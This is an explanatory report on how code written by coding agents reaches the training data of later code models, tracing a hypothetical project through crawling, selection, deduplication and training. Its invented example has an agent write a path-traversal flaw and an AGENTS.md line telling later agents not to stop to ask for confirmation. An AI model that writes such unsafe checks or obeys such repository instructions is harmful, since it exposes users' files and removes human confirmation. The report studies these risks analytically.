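# Agent-written public code as training data for later code models

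## How public code becomes training data

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it edit files, run commands and submit its own changes. Developers use hosting sites, mainly GitHub, to publish much of the code these agents write. AI companies collect code from the same sites to train code models, which are language models that read and write code, so later models learn partly from what earlier models wrote. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. It is much less clear what later models pick up from such code.

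In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent for a small web service for sharing files with colleagues. The agent puts a four-line comment above every function and starts the name of every function that answers a request with `handle_`. Before the service opens a file, it rejects any requested name that begins with a slash, then joins the name to the path of the shared folder, `/home/filedrop`. This check is unsafe because the name `../../etc/passwd` does not begin with a slash, but each `..` moves up one folder, so a stranger can read files outside the shared folder. This attack is known as path traversal. The agent also adds AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for any coding agent that works on the project later. One line reads "run the tests before every commit", and another reads "do not stop to ask for confirmation". The developer publishes the project as "filedrop", and some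 months later a company includes it in the public code it gathers for a new model.

A similar flaw exists in real code, though people spread it. For *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues searched GitHub for a short file-server snippet that joins the requested path to the current folder without checking it. They ran the projects they found, attacked them automatically and confirmed that 1,756 were exploitable. The snippet appeared around 2010 and spread through Stack Overflow answers and programming courses. Developers kept missing the flaw, probably because browsers remove the `..` from an address before sending it. When the team asked several chatbots for such a server, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable, as were 56 of 80 when the team asked for a secure one. The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and the team could not tell whether GitHub projects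 or tutorials had contributed more to the pattern.

### The five steps of the loop

| Step | What happens to filedrop | Who decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The agent writes the files | The developer, the agent's maker, the model's maker | Minutes to hours |
| Publication | The developer uploads the project | The project's owner, and reviewers if there are any | Seconds to days |
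| Collection | A crawler copies it into a training corpus | The AI company or the builder of a dataset | Weeks to years after publication |
| Training | The corpus changes a new model's weights | The AI company | Weeks to months |
| Deployment | Users of the new model generate code in turn | The AI company | Weeks to months after the newest data |

The developer who starts the loop chooses the task but has little control over the habits, meaning the measurable regularities in a model's output, such as the `handle_` names. Those come from the model and from the text that the agent sends it with the request. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Besides the user's prompt, the agents sent instructions, tool definitions and details of the working environment.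 Occasional revisions changed the rules on coding style and attribution. A company that edits these instructions can therefore change the style of the code that all its users later publish with the agent.

Even a project as obscure as filedrop deserves attention because the same agent serves many developers and is likely to give them similar answers. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which suggests that the templates came from a shared model rather than shared maintainers. Ten thousand copies of an unsafe check under different owners' names may influence later models, even though a single copy would be negligible in a large corpus.

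A repository is a project's files together with the record of their changes. A commit is one saved change in that record, with a message that describes it. The message may end with a commit trailer, a line such as "Co-authored-by" that names a contributor, which can be an agent. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project, which other people can review and reject. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat the pull request as a quality gate between generated code and future training data, since compilation, tests and human review can all stop a bad change there. They add that AI tools now produce pull requests faster than people can review them, and that AI increasingly does the reviewing. Filedrop's owner works alone and sends the commits straight to GitHub, without review by people or AI.

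### What a collector takes

The largest open dataset of code, according to its makers, is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which draws on 224 million GitHub repositories. Its crawler took one snapshot of each repository's main line of development and finished on 7 August 2025. After removing near-duplicates and low-quality files, Hugging Face published a training set of 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process. The preview of that training set includes even obscure projects, such as practice projects with a handful of commits and no stars, GitHub users' marks of approval. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a crawl from 2025 already includes substantial amounts of code that AI wrote or helped to write, but it gives no measurement.

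Other collectors run their own crawls and set their own rules. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) accepted only repositories with at least 10 stars, which would have excluded filedrop. The companies behind the best-known models disclose less, mostly in summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists source code among the model's training text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists datasets available through GitHub and Hugging Face, and open-source software among the crawled material. Neither summary lists individual projects. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

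The owner of filedrop therefore has more control over some corpora than others. Anyone can look a repository up in The Stack v3 and ask for its removal from later releases, but an outsider cannot confirm that a commercial corpus contains it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe crawlers that respect robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may fetch, but GitHub, rather than the repository owner, writes this file for its site.

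Training corpora also differ in which part of a repository they keep. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) distinguishes snapshot corpora, which hold only the latest version of each project, from full-file history corpora, which include every past version of a file as a training document, and edit corpora, which consist of the changes themselves. Snapshots were the norm for most of the last decade, but newer training sets also include the history. Chopra found that in a typical repository, all versions of all files together are about 19 times as large as the latest snapshot.

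Suppose filedrop's owner notices the unsafe check and repairs it. A snapshot taken after the repair contains only the safe file. A full history still contains every unsafe version, and an edit corpus contains the repair, with the flaw as the "before" and the fix as the "after". A snapshot also loses the one line that named the agent as a contributor, because commit trailers are stored in commit messages rather than in files. The Stack v3 does keep an identifier for the commit each snapshot came from, so a researcher could look up the message on GitHub if the repository still exists.

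### What training does with the text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. An algorithm runs the corpus through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ that actually came next. At the point where filedrop joins the requested name to the folder, the adjustment makes that continuation a little more probable in similar surroundings. The formula has no term for safety or for authorship, so an unsafe line from an agent counts exactly as much as a careful line from a person. It also counts for very little by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each put their training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and a project of 5,000 tokens is at most one part in two billion of that.

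Public code can be reused in later training stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a middle stage that reuses public repositories from Nvidia's pretraining corpus. It keeps repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file, then puts each project's README (its introductory file) first and places linked files near one another. Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves, for example through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a small-scale case that used GitHub repositories in the programming language Pharo both for pretraining, to teach the language's syntax and main features, and for fine-tuning, to teach realistic code completion.

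In the other form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule such as a test suite rates each attempt, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. At this stage, the model works inside repositories. Chopra notes that training sets for coding agents replay them at thousands of past commits. Post-training can reinforce a habit from pretraining or remove it, so an unsafe check in the corpus does not necessarily lead to unsafe checks in the code the released model writes. Companies do a lot of post-training; Anthropic calls that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 "substantial".

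One model's output can also reach another's weights without being published. OpenAI used its own models, including GPT-5.4, to generate synthetic training data for GPT-5.5. If two successive models from one company share a quirk, such private data is at least as plausible a cause as public code on GitHub. Here, "training channel" means only the public route, in which a model's published output reaches another model through a training corpus.

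Published code can become part of a released model's training data within months. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-5.5 ran from about 2018 to December 2025, and the model reached the European market on 23 April 2026, so files published in November 2025 could have been in the training data of a model released about five months later. Anthropic gives July 2026 as both the end of its crawl for Claude Opus 5 and the model's release date. These intervals are lower bounds on the delay for code, because neither company states how recent its code was or at which stage of training it added the newest data. Open datasets add a further delay, because outside teams cannot train on them until they are released. Hugging Face ended its crawl in August 2025 and released the resulting dataset in 2026.

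### Learning from a file and reading it at work

A coding agent can also come across filedrop with no training involved. Another developer downloads the repository and starts an agent in it. The agent loads AGENTS.md and sends its text to the model with the rest of the request. "Do not stop to ask for confirmation" takes effect at once, in this project only. The weights stay as they were, and when the session ends the effect ends with it. Deleting the file is a complete remedy. (One path does lead back to training, since Anthropic may train on coding sessions where the user has allowed it.)

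The training channel, by contrast, takes months, changes the weights, and reaches every user of the new model, including people who have never heard of filedrop. If the owner deletes AGENTS.md after the crawl, a model that has already trained on it does not change. During a session, the line about confirmation is an instruction for the agent to follow, but in pretraining the model learns to predict the line as a string of tokens, and getting better at predicting such lines does not necessarily make it more likely to obey them.

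The two effects are hard to tell apart in public code. Suppose an agent that runs on a newer model adds a feature to filedrop and writes a second `handle_` function with the same faulty check. It may have copied the name and the check from a neighbouring file, or the model may have learned them in training. To find out what the model has learned, a researcher would have to give it the same task in an empty folder. If the same pattern appeared there, that would suggest it came from the weights, but not that the model learned it from filedrop in particular. The two effects also reinforce each other, because code that an agent copies and commits becomes another instance for the next crawl to collect.

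### Three questions

Measurements of public code and open corpora can show whether agent-written code enters training data, at least for the corpora that outsiders can inspect. The quantity to measure is the agent share, the fraction of the tokens in a training corpus that coding agents wrote.

Laboratory training experiments give the best evidence of whether a model learns a particular property of its training data, because they can change that property and hold everything else constant. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code and found that few isolate a single property of a dataset in this way. They add that no one can reliably trace a deployed model's output back to the text behind it, because the training sources are undisclosed. Architecture, post-training and the prompt also affect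 the output.

Whether a habit grows or fades over model generations depends on how much of the corpus agents wrote and how strongly training amplifies the habit. To take invented numbers, if agents write the unsafe check in 60% of file-sharing services and people in 10%, and agents wrote 20% of the services in the corpus, the check appears in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of them. A new model that reproduces its corpus faithfully will write the check 20% of the time, a third as often as the earlier agents, so the habit fades. The ratio between a habit's frequency in the model and its frequency in the corpus is the amplification factor. In this example, a factor of three would hold the habit at 60%, and a higher one would make it grow. The threshold falls as the agents' share rises, and if agents wrote the entire corpus, any factor above one would make the habit grow. Researchers studying model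 collapse, the loss of quality and diversity when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, often examine that extreme. Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned code models on their own output, and the models ended below their starting point under every review rule they tried. A crawl that reaches back to 2018 is a milder case because it includes years of code from before coding agents existed.

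## How much public code coding agents write

To estimate how much of a corpus agents wrote, researchers must first identify the agents' code. Git, the software that keeps a repository's history, stores a name and an email address with each commit but has no field for whether a person or a model wrote the change. Researchers therefore search for traces that agents leave. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of more than 50 agents in 128,018 GitHub projects.

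### The traces and what they miss

The most direct trace of agent-written code is the commit trailer, such as the "Co-authored-by" line that Claude Code adds. Developers can turn this line off in the agent's settings, and agents such as OpenCode and Pi may not sign their commits at all. A trailer also attributes the whole commit to the agent, even if the developer wrote half of it by hand.

Some agents work under their own accounts, which makes their pull requests easy to count. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks pull requests in public repositories, describes its counts for three such agents (GitHub's Copilot agent, Jules and Devin) as exact. But in one week of October 2026, these three opened only about 49,000 of roughly 2.1 million agent-marked pull requests. The rest came from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, for which the tracker can give only estimates.

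Agents that work under a developer's account may still be identifiable from their pull requests, for example when the branch name starts with the agent's usual prefix. Codex users can change that prefix, though. Developers can also add their own commits to an agent's pull request, so crediting the agent with the whole pull request overstates how much it wrote. Counts based on pull requests also miss work that never goes through one, as with Filedrop, whose owner pushes commits straight to GitHub.

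An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not how much the agent wrote. Some developers keep these files out of the repository by listing them in its `.gitignore` file. That entry may then be the only trace of the agent, although a developer could have copied it from another project without using the agent.

None of these traces covers the suggestions that developers accept one line at a time in an editor, so a count of agent activity leaves out some AI-written code.

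### Two studies of adoption

On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the 128,018 projects contained agent files, and 11.51% of the rest had agent commits. In total, 22.20% of the projects had at least one of the two, and Robbes and colleagues put the upper estimate at 28.66%. All 128,018 projects existed in August 2025, when coding agents had been around for only a few months.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) then examined 12,794 newer projects, created after 29 August 2025, and repeated their search on 127,670 of the older ones. Every project had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and none was a fork (a copy of another project). In early April 2026, 7,680 of the newer projects had agent files or matching `.gitignore` entries, and another 1,510 had agent commits but no such files. Together, these 9,190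 projects make up 71.8% of the newer sample, compared with 26.5% for the older projects.

The team calls these estimates conservative because they include only projects with a visible trace. For a higher estimate, it looked at projects with agent files or `.gitignore` entries, only 73% of which had a detectable agent commit. If commit traces identify the same share of agent-using projects elsewhere, the count rises from 1,510 projects to about 2,060, and adoption among the newer projects rises to 76.2%.

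These percentages treat a project with a single agent commit in the same way as a project that an agent wrote from start to finish. The team therefore also calculated the proportion of each project's commits that agents wrote or co-wrote. It reports that this proportion was above 20% in 41.2% of newer projects and 21.1% of older ones, and it describes the first figure as a share of all the newer projects. That cannot be right. Only 23.0% of the projects in this distribution had no agent commits, while 28.2% of the full sample had no agent trace of any kind. The base appears to be the projects with agent files. The study's other counts make it possible to calculate the distribution over every project, at least approximately:

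| Commits with detected agent involvement | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 79% |
| Less than 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% to 5% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% to 20% | 12% | 7% |
| More than 20% | 27% | 5% |

On this basis, about 27% of newer projects relied heavily on agents, rather than 41%. But heavy use was more than five times as common in newer projects as in older ones, compared with twice as common in the published distribution. In many of the newer projects that used agents most, agents had a part in more than 80% of commits.

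The true proportions may be even higher. The median commit without an agent trace added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more at a time. They suspect that many of these commits came from agents that left no trace, but they have not confirmed it.

The sample may also exaggerate how common agents are on GitHub as a whole. A project at most seven months old needed 100 commits to qualify, and a project with an agent is likely to reach that number sooner. Many of the newer projects were themselves tools for AI agents, and one developer owned 110 of the projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft. Filedrop has too few stars and commits to have qualified. The 71.8% therefore applies to active young projects that have attracted some attention.

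### GitHub's figures for 2026

GitHub can count activity across the whole site, including private repositories. Its annual report, Octoverse 2026, appeared on 28 October 2026 and covers the twelve months to the end of September. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese news article about the report, agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

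"Started" means an agent wrote the first draft, though people may have changed it afterwards. In September, developers merged 90% of the pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, they had merged a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the rest.

The proportion also depends on the programming language. GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but in only 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. A corpus of recent Java code would therefore probably contain a smaller share of agent-written code than a TypeScript corpus of the same age. Agents may also be changing which languages people publish in. Among repositories created in 2026, TypeScript was the main language of 35% of those that showed signs of agent use and 24% of those that did not. This is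 partly the choice of developers, who may prefer languages in which an agent's mistakes are easier to catch. But when nobody specifies a language, agents choose TypeScript more often than any other.

Among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. This supports the team's suspicion that requiring at least 100 commits in adoption studies favours projects that use agents.

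### Why the commit counts disagree

@IT gives 34.3 billion commits for the year, in public and private repositories together. Yet GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) had reported "nearly 1 billion commits" for the previous year, which would mean an increase of more than thirtyfold. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), an article for company founders, reproduces a revised series from the new report that looks quite different:

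| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion |
| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion |

The earlier figure almost certainly counted pushes, each of which uploads one or more commits to GitHub. The exact figure in the 2025 report was 986 million, twelve times the report's monthly average of 82.19 million pushes. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" for this number in its title and "commits" in its text.

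Private repositories explain most of the remaining gap between 986 million pushes and 6.7 billion. The 2025 report covered only public activity unless otherwise stated, and according to the report, 81.5% of contributions were in private repositories. If the 986 million were public pushes, they made up about 15% of the revised total, close to the 18.5% of contributions that were public. The two reports also define their years slightly differently.

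The confusion over the 2025 total exaggerated the growth in 2026. In April, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, compared a rate of 275 million commits a week with "1 billion commits in 2025", and Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took its headline from the comparison. That rate comes to 14.3 billion a year, only 11% more than the revised 12.9 billion for 2025. Commits rose steeply later in the year, from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). The amount of lasting code probably did not also grow two and a half times between August and September, since an agent can save the same work in a few large commits or many small ones.

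It is less clear which repositories the pull-request figures cover. The revised count of 538 million merged pull requests for 2025 is close to the 518.7 million that the earlier report listed among its public figures. The new total may therefore cover only public repositories, or GitHub may have changed how it counts them.

The 110 million agent-started pull requests in September probably include private ones. Amplifying's figure for public repositories is 2.1 million marked pull requests a week, or about 9 million a month, a twelfth of GitHub's number. A similar gap existed in the spring. ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a Finnish report on figures from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, reports that agent-related pull requests grew from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on the news site The Information, gives more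 than 17 million for March 2026. Microsoft's figures also include 380 million pushes in the first quarter, which is far too few for all of GitHub but plausible for its public repositories. GitHub may also recognise agent work that carries no public mark, so private repositories may not explain the whole difference.

The public figures matter more for training data, because a crawler cannot collect private repositories, but they vary widely. In Amplifying's sample, 32.5% of public pull requests carried an agent's mark in the period to 27 September 2026. For Octoverse 2026, GitHub sampled public repositories created since 2022 and sorted them by industry. Agents had opened about 9% of pull requests in construction, the highest proportion of any industry, and less than 3% in mining, health care and agriculture. This sample includes repositories from before coding agents were common, which probably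 explains part of the difference from Amplifying's figure. In open-source projects that much other software depends on, agents still opened fewer pull requests than people by mid-2026, according to AI World (2026).

### From activity to the agent share

Even a perfect count of agents' public activity would not show what share of a training corpus agents wrote. In a hypothetical example, a collector copies three public projects: a web application begun this year, a ten-year-old library and filedrop.

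| Agents' part | Filedrop | Web application | Old library | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with a trace | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Pull requests | None opened | 10 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 40% |
| Commits | 3 of 3 | 77 of 97 | 120 of 900 | 20% |
| Tokens in the latest version | 5,000 of 5,000 | 80,000 of 95,000 | 15,000 of 900,000 | 10% |

All four percentages are correct, but only the last is the share of this small corpus that agents wrote. Most of the text comes from the old library, and people wrote nearly all of that library before agents existed. This older code does not affect the share of projects, and it has little effect on the share of pull requests if the developers adopted pull requests only recently.

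Agents' share of tokens can be higher than their share of commits. In the older projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median agent-assisted commit added 30 lines, compared with 10 for the median human commit. If agents made 20% of commits and these medians were typical of all commits, agents would have added 43% of the new lines. Later commits may delete or rewrite those lines before a crawler takes its snapshot.

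Age matters most for a corpus that spans many years. The agent share is roughly the fraction of the corpus written since coding agents came into use, multiplied by the fraction of that recent text that agents wrote. If a fifth of the tokens are recent and agents wrote 40% of those, the agent share is 8%. A company that also trains on web pages and books has a lower share, because the share is measured over every token in the corpus. Selection also affects the share, since a collector may keep agent-written files more or less often than others.

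The Stack v3 can't include any of the 12,794 newer projects, because its crawl ended in August 2025, three weeks before the earliest date any of them could have begun. The 71.8% figure therefore doesn't apply to it. Agents were also much less active at the time. GitHub counted just over 1 million pull requests from its own Copilot coding agent between May and September 2025, when users were creating about 47.5 million pull requests a month. Other agents were also in use, but the agent share of The Stack v3 is probably small. A crawl in late 2026 would probably contain a much larger share.

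The agent-written share of a corpus also depends on whether it stores the full file at every commit or only a snapshot of each repository. If agents commit more often than people, a history corpus contains more versions of their files, so the agent-written share can be higher than in a snapshot of the same repositories. The steep rise in commits during 2026 could therefore affect history corpora more than snapshots.

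None of these sources gives token counts by author, so they do not support a range for the agent share of any existing corpus. The 29% estimate for Python functions in the United States is closer to such a count because it concerns the code itself rather than traces around it, but it covers only one language and one country and includes all kinds of AI assistance. A researcher could establish a rough minimum for The Stack v3 by starting from the commit identifier kept with each snapshot, using Git to find the commit that last changed each line, and adding up the tokens in lines from commits that carry an agent's trace. This method would count agent commits without such a trace as human.

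## Which agent-written files survive data selection

The builder of a training corpus discards most of what a crawler collects. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face cut 113.7 terabytes of code to a training set of 15.9 terabytes, and 51 million of the 224 million repositories lost every file. This selection changes the agent share only if agents' files survive more or less often than people's. Suppose agents wrote a fraction a of the tokens before selection, and a token from an agent is r times as likely to survive as a token from a person. The agent share after selection is then

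a·r / (a·r + 1 − a).

If data selection keeps agent-written files at 1.5 times the rate of other files, a 10% share of agent-written files rises to 14%. If it keeps them at half the rate, the share falls to 5%. Corpus builders tend to publish their selection rules rather than these relative rates, so the rules are the best guide to whether selection raises or lowers the share.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) documents an open pipeline in unusual detail, and Hugging Face reused most of it for The Stack v3. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a newer corpus with two sets of repository code, a broad one for general pretraining and an algorithmic one of about 400 billion tokens for later training. To follow filedrop through these pipelines, suppose it is a Python project from June 2025 with no stars and no licence.

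### The snapshot, stars and licences

All three corpora hold only the latest version of each repository's main branch. Work that an agent leaves on another branch stays out unless someone merges it. Filedrop's owner pushes straight to the main branch, so a crawler can reach everything the agent wrote.

A crawl can miss new projects. Tu and colleagues took their list of about 192 million repositories from metadata that ended in July 2025, but their downloads ran to October. The crawl could therefore include agent-written code added to older projects in September, but not projects started that month. Omitting new projects lowers the share of agent-written code, because agents are more common in them.

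Minimum star counts have a similar effect. Projects need time to collect stars, so a rule such as the 10-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* excludes many young projects. The rule does not depend on who wrote the code, though. Robbes and colleagues found agent traces in most of the new projects they examined, all of which had at least 10 stars. The Stack v3 sets a minimum only for forks, which need five stars.

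The licence filter also does not depend on who wrote the code. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms, but they kept code with no licence. The Stack v3 follows the same rule, so it keeps filedrop, which has no licence. Nvidia's Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1, one of the sources for *daVinci-LLM*, would exclude filedrop because Nvidia kept only permissively licensed repositories. Owners can also opt out, but few do. Requests from 91 users and organisations removed 1,561 repositories from The Stack v2.

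Asay argues in *Artificial Code* that much AI-written software has no copyright protection in the United States, because copyright requires a human author. A copyleft licence on such code may therefore have little legal force, but the licence filter removes the code anyway. Asay expects companies to rely on trade secrets and patents instead of copyright, which would leave less new code for crawlers to collect.

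### Markdown, hidden files and commit messages

AGENTS.md is a Markdown file, like most READMEs. Lozhkov and colleagues kept most of their Markdown because they expected it to contain documentation, but cut their HTML to 100 gigabytes. Markdown files made up 81 million of the 528 million source files in the training set for their largest model.

Selection rules for hidden files, whose names begin with a dot, vary between datasets. Hugging Face lists no rule against them, and one repository in its preview includes web-server rewrite rules of the kind that usually sit in a hidden file called `.htaccess`. Tu and colleagues drop hidden files unless they appear on a list of exceptions, along with everything in editor, build and dependency folders. A dataset can therefore keep instructions to an agent in a visible AGENTS.md but drop the same instructions in a hidden file.

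| Part of filedrop | The Stack v3 training set | UltraData-Code, broad set | UltraData-Code, algorithmic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server code | Stays, unless a near-duplicate replaces it | Stays, unless deduplication removes it | Probably drops out |
| AGENTS.md | Stays | Stays | Drops out, because the set has no Markdown |
| A hidden instruction file | May stay, if the software recognises its format | Drops out, unless it is on the list of exceptions | Drops out |
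| Commit messages | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The algorithmic set covers 11 languages but not TypeScript, which agents favour, so the omission probably lowers the share of agent-written files. *MidTool* (2026) describes a narrower selection for training models to use tools, which keeps only folders with names such as "docs", "examples" and "tutorials" from the repositories it accepts. Filedrop has no such folder and would contribute nothing, but an agent that writes a long tutorial for every project could contribute a lot of text.

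The Stack v3 stores details such as a star count and a creation date beside each repository, but a model trains on them only if its builders add them to the training text. Lozhkov and colleagues added only the repository's name and the file paths, and did so half of the time.

Commit messages can enter the training data as a separate dataset. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an earlier model from the same project, describes 64 gigabytes of commit data. The team collected only commits that changed a single file, so Filedrop's first commit, which created several files, would not have qualified.

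### Filters for generated files

Filters for "generated" files target the output of build tools, not agent-written code. Build tools have long produced source files automatically, for example when a compiler turns the description of a data format into Python code. These files are repetitive and often huge, and they usually begin with a warning not to edit them by hand.

Lozhkov and colleagues used software that recognises common kinds of generated file. They also searched the first five lines of each file for phrases such as "auto-generated" and "this file is generated". Filedrop's files contain no such phrase, so they pass. The Stack v3 identifies generated files in much the same way, and Hugging Face warns that its label for them may be unreliable.

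Tu and colleagues search the first 1,000 characters of a file for phrases such as "generated by" and "do not edit". This check covers 60 of their 160 file types, including Markdown, and removed about 137 million files. It would remove filedrop's README from UltraData-Code if the README began with "Generated by Claude Code", but none of the five phrases that Lozhkov and colleagues list would match it. The filter therefore removes agent-written files that their owners label and keeps the unlabelled ones. It could also remove an instruction file by accident, since a line such as "do not edit the files in the build folder" contains one of the phrases.

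For the algorithmic set, a language model sorted a sample of files into categories, and a smaller classifier then sorted the rest. The team discards one category in the Python prompt, which is for "Code not written by humans" or code without meaningful content. That description seems to cover filedrop, but the signs listed in the prompt are the usual warning phrases, database migrations, lock files and the output of particular build tools. Agent-written code has none of these by default.

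### Duplicates

Public code contains many copies. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, attributes the removal of nearly 70% of the raw data for CodeParrot, an earlier Python dataset, to duplication. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a fingerprint of each file's contents, which Hugging Face does so that it stores each distinct file only once.

Near-duplicates require a measure of similarity. The usual method splits each file into all its runs of five consecutive tokens and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

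J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

J is 1 for identical files and 0 for files with no run in common. In The Stack v2 and v3, two files count as near-duplicates if J is at least 0.7. MinHash estimates J from a short signature of each file, which avoids comparing billions of full files with one another.

This method detects copied text much better than similar ideas. Suppose an agent writes nearly the same 400-token file server for two developers. Each file contains 396 runs of five tokens, and changing one token alters up to five of them. If 14 tokens differ, spread evenly through the file, 70 runs differ in each version. J is 326/466, just under 0.7, so both files stay. A different folder name, a few different variable names and a reworded comment would be enough. The unsafe path check can therefore survive in thousands of files that no deduplication step flags as duplicates.

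The Stack v3 keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, while UltraData-Code, by Tu and colleagues, keeps about half of each group. If agents put nearly the same file into 1,000 projects, The Stack v3 would contain one copy and UltraData-Code about 500.

In their Python data, deduplication removed 45.5% of the files. Because the rule never removes more than half of a group, at least 91% of the files must have belonged to a group. Files from these groups still made up at least 83% of what remained, so repeated boilerplate's share of the data fell only slightly.

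Tu and colleagues also link two Python files only if at least three of the 17 bands in their signatures match. Each band has 15 values and matches with a probability of about J¹⁵. This implies that the pipeline links a pair with a J of 0.9 about 71% of the time, but a pair with a J of 0.8 only about 2% of the time. (Files can also end up in one group through a third file that resembles both.) Two versions of an agent's template therefore have to be very similar before the rule applies to them.

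All three corpora keep the copy from the repository with the most stars, so an established project's copy usually displaces filedrop's. If neither repository has stars or forks, The Stack v2 keeps the copy with the latest commit, which would favour an agent's recent version. In the same case, The Stack v3 keeps a permissively licensed copy first and then the one from the older repository, which would more often favour a person's original. But the copies are nearly identical, so this choice affects who wrote the surviving file more than what a model learns from it.

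### Quality scores

The Stack v2 and v3 use simple measurements to filter out bad files, excluding most source files in which lines average more than 100 characters or letters make up less than a quarter of the text. Filedrop passes easily, as most neatly formatted code does. Lozhkov and colleagues also scanned for malware, but a mistake like the one in filedrop's path check does not look like malware.

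Many newer pipelines add a model that scores each file. Typically, a large language model rates a sample, and a small classifier learns to predict those ratings for the rest of the corpus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes sorting code by score into medium quality (2.5 to 6) and high quality (above 6). Its developers also moved their harsher fixed rules into this scoring stage, so a file that breaks one can still stay.

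Agent-written code may do well when language models rate the files. Tu and colleagues observe that such ratings often give more weight to educational value or presentation and little to a program's logic. Filedrop has a four-line comment above every function, consistent names and a README, all of which could raise its rating even though its path check is unsafe. Language models may also give higher scores to code written in the style they produce. This is plausible but unproven. A direct test would compare the scores of agent-written and human-written files that do the same job.

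The effect of such a preference depends on the score threshold. Tu and colleagues set theirs at 3 out of 10, which kept 92.3% of Python files, so even a strong preference for agents' style could change little. It would matter more in a corpus that kept only the highest-scoring files. Long comments can also count against a file. For 55 file types, Tu and colleagues require programming keywords to make up at least 5% of the text, and prose comments lower that share.

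The test for algorithmic content is much harder to pass. Tu and colleagues sort Python files by their main purpose, and only 3.7% mainly implement algorithms. Other files can still pass if they contain enough self-contained problem-solving logic. Filedrop mostly receives requests and opens files, so it would probably fail, as would many of the web applications that agents build.

Builders have a good reason to select this way. Tu and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens from either the broad or the algorithmic set. The algorithmic set raised the model's score on EvalPlus, a collection of Python programming tests, by 7.8 percentage points more than the broad set did. If other builders get the same result, ordinary projects such as filedrop will remain common in early pretraining but become rare in later stages.

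A few dataset builders try to exclude AI-written text. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of functions and their documentation, used simple rules to detect AI-generated documentation. The quality filters above have a different aim, and can favor agent-written code for its tidy comments.

### "Real" code and synthetic code

After selection, developers decide how many times a model trains on each part of the corpus. The largest StarCoder2 model trained for about four and a half epochs, or complete passes, over its 913 billion tokens, so it processed each surviving file four or five times.

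Builders often give repository code more weight than code they generate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes three epochs of repository code and two of synthetic code in the main phase of pretraining. Models derived the synthetic code from repository files in five forms: reviews, questions and answers, rewritten versions, teaching dialogues and translations into other programming languages. If filedrop appeared in the repository code and in all five forms of synthetic code, the model would train on it or a derivative of it 13 times. A rewritten version might preserve the unsafe check, which a review might point out.

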